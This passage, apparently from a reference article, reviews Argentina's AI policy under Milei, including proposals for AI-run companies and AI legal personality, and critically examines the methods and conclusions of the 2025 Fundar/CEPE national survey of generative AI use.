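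The government has attracted more interest than the article found in January 2025, partly because of the cheap energy it advertises. But the article's point about unstable policy has held up well. Investors who are waiting for an election are worried about the same kind of policy changes that ended the previous AI initiatives.

### From no rules to companies run by AI

At first, Milei's promise of deregulation seemed to mean only that he would propose no AI rules. In 2026 he went further and proposed a legal form for AI-run companies. La Nación asked a group of experts about the proposal that July in *Las incógnitas y oportunidades alrededor de las sociedades administradas por IA* (2026). The following month Milei celebrated a mention in The Economist, but the article attacked the plan, as La Nación noted in *Milei celebró que hablaran de él en The Economist* (2026).

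Culshaw (2026) reports in *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”* that by late September the government was backing a bill to give AI "legal personality". Technology analysts told her it was a leap into the void. The authors wanted Argentina to debate at length questions such as whether software can own property or answer for debts, but the government chose to move fast on this one.

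In November 2026, Peronist deputies presented a bill to protect workers from AI. It includes retraining, priority for moving people to other jobs, and penalties for companies that don't comply, as Sieira (2026) reports in *Diputados impulsan proyecto de "protección laboral" frente a la inteligencia artificial*. Senators from Milei's party refused to take up a ban on AI-generated nudes of women and girls, according to Sullivan in *Enojo con LLA*.

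None of this is likely to become law quickly. Brovelli wrote in *Cuenta regresiva para el fin de las sesiones ordinarias* that the ordinary session was due to end on 30 November, that the government was running out of time for further deregulation, and that the opposition had passed no initiatives all year.

### Reception

Other researchers have reached a similar diagnosis. Daniel Martello and Gabriela Robiolo of Universidad Austral wrote about the Latin American AI Index, which ranks Argentina sixth in the region. The country is strong in innovation and talent but behind in adoption, governance and active policies, according to Universidad Austral's *Argentina and artificial intelligence* (2026). Some agreement is to be expected, because Luvini and colleagues based their four conditions on the 2024 edition of the same index. An interdisciplinary Argentine study also called for a national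 strategy in June 2026, but it is not independent confirmation either, since Universidad Austral's *Argentina 2035* (2026) links it to Robiolo.

The data centre argument has also appeared elsewhere, though it may not have come from this article. In Perfil's *Argentinos* (2026), the columnist Adrián Genesir calls Argentines the caretakers of other people's AI and asks how much of the US$25 billion would stay in the country.

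The foreign ministry's paper covers the value chain, talent and data centres and has 76 footnotes, but it does not cite this article or anything else by Fundar. It is unclear whether any official has responded to the authors directly, or how often other academics have cited them.

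## Asking the public: the 2025 national survey of AI use

The article on AI production had no figures on how many Argentines use AI. Fundar and CEPE, Di Tella's policy centre, surveyed Argentines about this in August and September 2025. Almost half of the respondents used AI, mostly now and then and without paying. The authors conclude that Argentina's main challenge is education, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on use.

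### The sample and the definition

The polling company Netquest asked 1,589 adults from its online panel 34 closed questions. It set quotas for sex, age, education, socioeconomic level and region so the sample would resemble the adult population in the 2022 census. Avenburg and colleagues then gave more weight to people with little education or a low socioeconomic level, and dropped anyone who failed a question designed to check attention.

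The questionnaire began by defining "AI" as only generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, and listed ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot as examples. Having a bank that uses AI to detect fraud would therefore not make someone a user.

The authors call this a convenience sample and acknowledge that it leaves out people without internet access. Quotas can't fix that or correct for other differences between people who join panels and those who don't. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which relies on a similar panel, warns that such samples also tend to include too many well-educated and politically active people.

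### Who uses AI, and what for

Of all respondents, 45.5% used generative AI for personal purposes and another 21.8% were considering it. Use varied widely between groups:

| Group | Personal use |
|---|---|
| Completed university | 61.7% |
| Completed secondary school or some university | 52.9% |
| Did not complete secondary school | 29.5% |
| High income | 58.9% |
| Middle income | 45.3% |
| Low income | 29.7% |
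| Born 1997–2012 (adults only) | 63.9% |
| Born 1981–1996 | 45% |
| Born 1965–1980 | 38.4% |
| Born 1946–1964 | 29% |

The figure was slightly higher for women (48.2%) than for men (43.1%). The results are broken down by one characteristic at a time, so it is unclear how much of the education gap reflects differences in income or age.

Among AI users, 28.5% used it almost every day (about 13% of the whole sample), and 2.1% paid for it. The most common purpose was finding information or getting help with everyday tasks and paperwork (69% of users). One in five used it for open-ended conversation or therapeutic support, which was more common among users who had not finished secondary school (25.4%) than among those with a degree (11.1%).

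### At work

Among respondents with a job, 27.5% said they were using generative AI for work or exploring its use. That figure probably includes some people who had only tried it. The share was 36.4% among people with a degree and 13.2% among those who had not finished secondary school.

Employers did little to support AI use at work. Of the people who used AI at work, 82.2% relied on free versions, and only 6.2% said their organisation paid. 13.7% had received training from their employer, and 16% said their organisation had an official AI strategy. Workers should know whether they have taken a course or have a paid account, so these answers are some of the survey's best evidence. Dergarabedian (2026) reports in *La baja inversión y la escasa adopción frenan la IA en Argentina* that a later study by San Andrés University similarly found that few Argentine companies formally adopt AI.

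The authors call use at work "still superficial" because 71% of these workers used AI to look for information, while only 26.2% used it to analyse data and 11.5% to automate programming. But respondents could name several uses, and the shares add up to 214%, so workers in this group named about two uses each on average.

In the most favourable result, 89.1% of people using AI at work said it made their work easier, counting the 62.2% who did the same tasks in less time and the 26.9% who did more tasks. Avenburg and colleagues treat this as a positive effect on productivity, but nobody timed the work or checked its quality. The group also excludes people who had tried AI at work and given up, and it is fairly small. Even if all 1,589 respondents had jobs, 27.5% of them would be only 437 people.

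Time savings can also hide mistakes. KPMG's *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of Argentine results from a University of Melbourne study, reports that 53% had made mistakes at work because of AI and 68% had relied on AI output at work without checking its accuracy. The authors cite the study's global averages but don't use its Argentine results.

### Trust, risks and jobs

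Argentines were cautious about AI but not hostile to it. When asked how they felt about its advance, 40.5% chose *expectante* (roughly "waiting to see"), 30.3% were optimistic and 10.6% were pessimistic. Trust in AI and its results was moderate for 48.1%, high for 11%, and low or absent for 26.1%.

The risks that worried people most were ethics, privacy and security (39.6%), loss of critical thinking and creativity (31.8%), and job losses (20.6%). Misinformation, bias and AI errors together reached 14.6%. The order partly reflects how the team grouped the answers, because one option combined ethics, privacy and security, which are different worries.

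In the survey, 43% expected AI to change their own job a lot over the next five years. The authors conclude that Argentine workers see AI as a complement to their work and are less afraid of losing their jobs than workers elsewhere. For the second claim, they compare the 20.6% who picked job losses from a list of risks with the 41% who feared losing their job in a survey by the consultancy BCG. These figures aren't comparable, because someone who fears losing their job may still worry more about another risk on the list, such as privacy. In a 2026 poll that asked about jobs in a different way, 54% of Argentines thought AI could replace human workers, according to Perfil's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

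### Which regulation?

The survey found that 61% wanted regulation of AI use in Argentina and 18.7% did not. Support was strongest among the oldest respondents (71.5%), but it was 57% in the youngest group. This majority support for regulation conflicts with Milei's earlier promise to keep AI free of rules.

But the government can't tell from this result which rules to write. The summary refers to "specific regulation", while the detailed results refer to regulation of AI use in general. A stricter personal data law would fit the second description but perhaps not the first. In the KPMG figures, 71% of Argentines thought regulation was necessary, but only 13% knew of any AI rules or policies in the country. Many probably supported the idea of regulation without having a particular law in mind.

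A separate question about the role of the state is a little more informative:

- regulate use to protect rights: 45.6%
- guarantee fair and equal access: 24.6%
- stay out of it: 20.8%
- fund national research and development: 19.3%
- promote AI use in the public sector: 15.1%

The least popular option is close to what four of the survey's authors, including Yankelevich, had recommended months earlier, when they called for a state that uses AI well. El Cronista reported a similar finding from the philanthropic organisation Luminate, whose survey showed that Argentines distrust the state's use of AI. The recommendation may still be right, but a government that follows it may have to persuade the public first.

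### Is the main challenge education?

Avenburg and colleagues argue that Argentines have taken up AI faster than they have come to understand it. Only 11.9% of respondents rated their knowledge as advanced, while 40.1% called it intermediate and 39.3% basic. Few users had any formal training. When asked what held back their use of AI, 49.3% of all respondents mentioned a lack of knowledge or doubts about its usefulness, 27% ethics and privacy, and 17.5% cost or difficulty of access. Avenburg and colleagues conclude that AI adoption will depend more on education than on infrastructure, and they recommend digital literacy, workplace training and measures to build "informed trust".

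Everyone in the survey was already online, so it left out the people for whom access would matter most and could hardly have found that access was the main problem. The opening summary correctly refers to "connected adults", but the conclusions refer to almost half of all adults in Argentina. If one adult in ten were offline, for example, and none of them used AI, the share of personal users would fall from 45.5% to about 41%.

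The 49.3% is ambiguous too, because the survey used the same option for people who don't know how to use ChatGPT and people who have tried it and found it useless for their job. A course might help the first group but might not help the second, so it is unclear how many people would benefit from training.

The evidence on understanding is weak because people rated themselves. The authors say that Argentines understand AI less well than the global average, and they compare the 11.9% who claim advanced knowledge with the 67% in an Ipsos poll who said they had a good understanding of what AI is. The questions differ, and many people who rated their knowledge "intermediate" would probably have said yes to the Ipsos question. In the same comparison, the authors also cite the 48% with moderate trust in AI, which doesn't measure understanding.

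The paper's strongest claim is that digital literacy and trust in institutions are the "true determinants" of inclusive and productive adoption. Supporting it would require showing at least that people with more knowledge or trust use AI more or better, but the paper includes no such comparison. The survey also measured trust in AI systems, not in institutions. Even if there were a clear link, AI use could be the cause, since people learn about AI by using it.

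Training is still a sensible policy. The KPMG figures on mistakes and unchecked output support it better than the self-ratings do, because they describe what people did. But a government cannot learn from either survey whether spending on courses would achieve more than spending the same amount on cheaper internet access.

The authors also write that public policy should make AI use thoughtful, ethical and productive rather than speed it up. This is a change of emphasis for the four of them who had also signed the article on AI production, whose two-speed approach called for spreading AI use immediately.

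### Other surveys of Argentines

Avenburg and colleagues describe their survey as the first national one on how Argentines use and see generative AI. Earlier surveys covered parts of the subject. *Encuesta de usos de ChatGPT en Argentina* (Zukerfeld, Rabosto and colleagues, 2023) reported preliminary results on how often people used ChatGPT, how it affected their productivity and whether it replaced some of their tasks. The Reuters Institute included Argentina in a six-country survey in 2024.

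In June and July 2025, just before Fundar and CEPE started their survey, the Reuters Institute repeated its own with about 2,000 people in Argentina. It asked about 13 AI tools by name and counted people who had used at least one in the past week. Argentina had the highest weekly use of the six countries, ahead of the United States at 36%. By late 2026, the institute's figure for Argentina had risen from 21% to 68% in two years, according to Costa's *Según Oxford, la Argentina lidera el boom del uso de la inteligencia* (2026).

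The two surveys are hard to compare. Fundar and CEPE asked separately about personal use and use at work, and they grouped people who use AI a few times a week with those who use it a few times a month. A list of product names may also remind people of tools they don't think of as AI, such as the assistant inside WhatsApp. Still, the steep rise Costa reports suggests that the 45.5% figure was out of date within a year. Two other surveys also found high use. Perfil's 2026 figure was 80%, and *Hablemos sobre inteligencia artificial*, a report by the Buenos Aires province ombudsman (Defensoría del Pueblo bonaerense), found that only 10% of respondents never used AI.

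Opinion seems to have changed less than use. *Entre el escepticismo y el temor al desempleo* (Menghini, 2026) found that 30.7% of Argentines in June 2026 thought AI would improve their lives, close to the 30.3% who called themselves optimistic in 2025. Ipsos (2026) found that 43% of Argentines were excited and 44% nervous about products that use AI. Argentina was the least excited of the six Latin American countries compared.

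### Press coverage and companion surveys

The survey's clearest press coverage is a 2026 article in El Cronista about AI in Argentine companies. The article doesn't mention Yankelevich. The CEPE economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati spoke for the survey, saying that the gap between talk and reality was "enormous" and that most workers used AI like "a sophisticated Google".

The newspaper made the results look worse than they were. It wrote that 71% of workers who use AI do so *only* to look for information, but many of them named other uses too. It also presented the 49.3% who lacked knowledge or doubted AI's usefulness as a share of people who don't use AI, although the figure covers all respondents.

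The same team ran a smaller survey in Uruguay, questioning 500 people online in August 2025 (Avenburg, Bendersky and colleagues, *Encuesta Nacional sobre Adopción de IA en Uruguay*, 2025). They found that 41.8% used AI for personal purposes and 58.4% favoured regulation, both slightly below the figures for Argentina. They also found that 20.6% used AI at work, but this is a share of all respondents, so it isn't comparable with Argentina's 27.5%, which is a share of people with jobs.

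The Uruguayan report still contains some text from the Argentine one. On one page, men are ahead of women in AI use, but a later page repeats the Argentine figures, with women ahead. The methods annex describes the Argentine sample of 1,589. In one result that does appear to be Uruguayan, people with no more than secondary education were slightly more likely to claim a high level of understanding (15.5%) than people with more education (13.8%), which counts against relying on self-rated knowledge. The gap is too small to mean much in a sample of 500, but it doesn't support the report's statement that understanding rises with education.

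Fundar and CEPE also ran a pilot survey of Argentine companies, whose results could be used to check what workers said about strategies and training. They expected to repeat the surveys every six months, so the next round would have been due in early 2026. It is unclear whether that round took place or they have published the company results.
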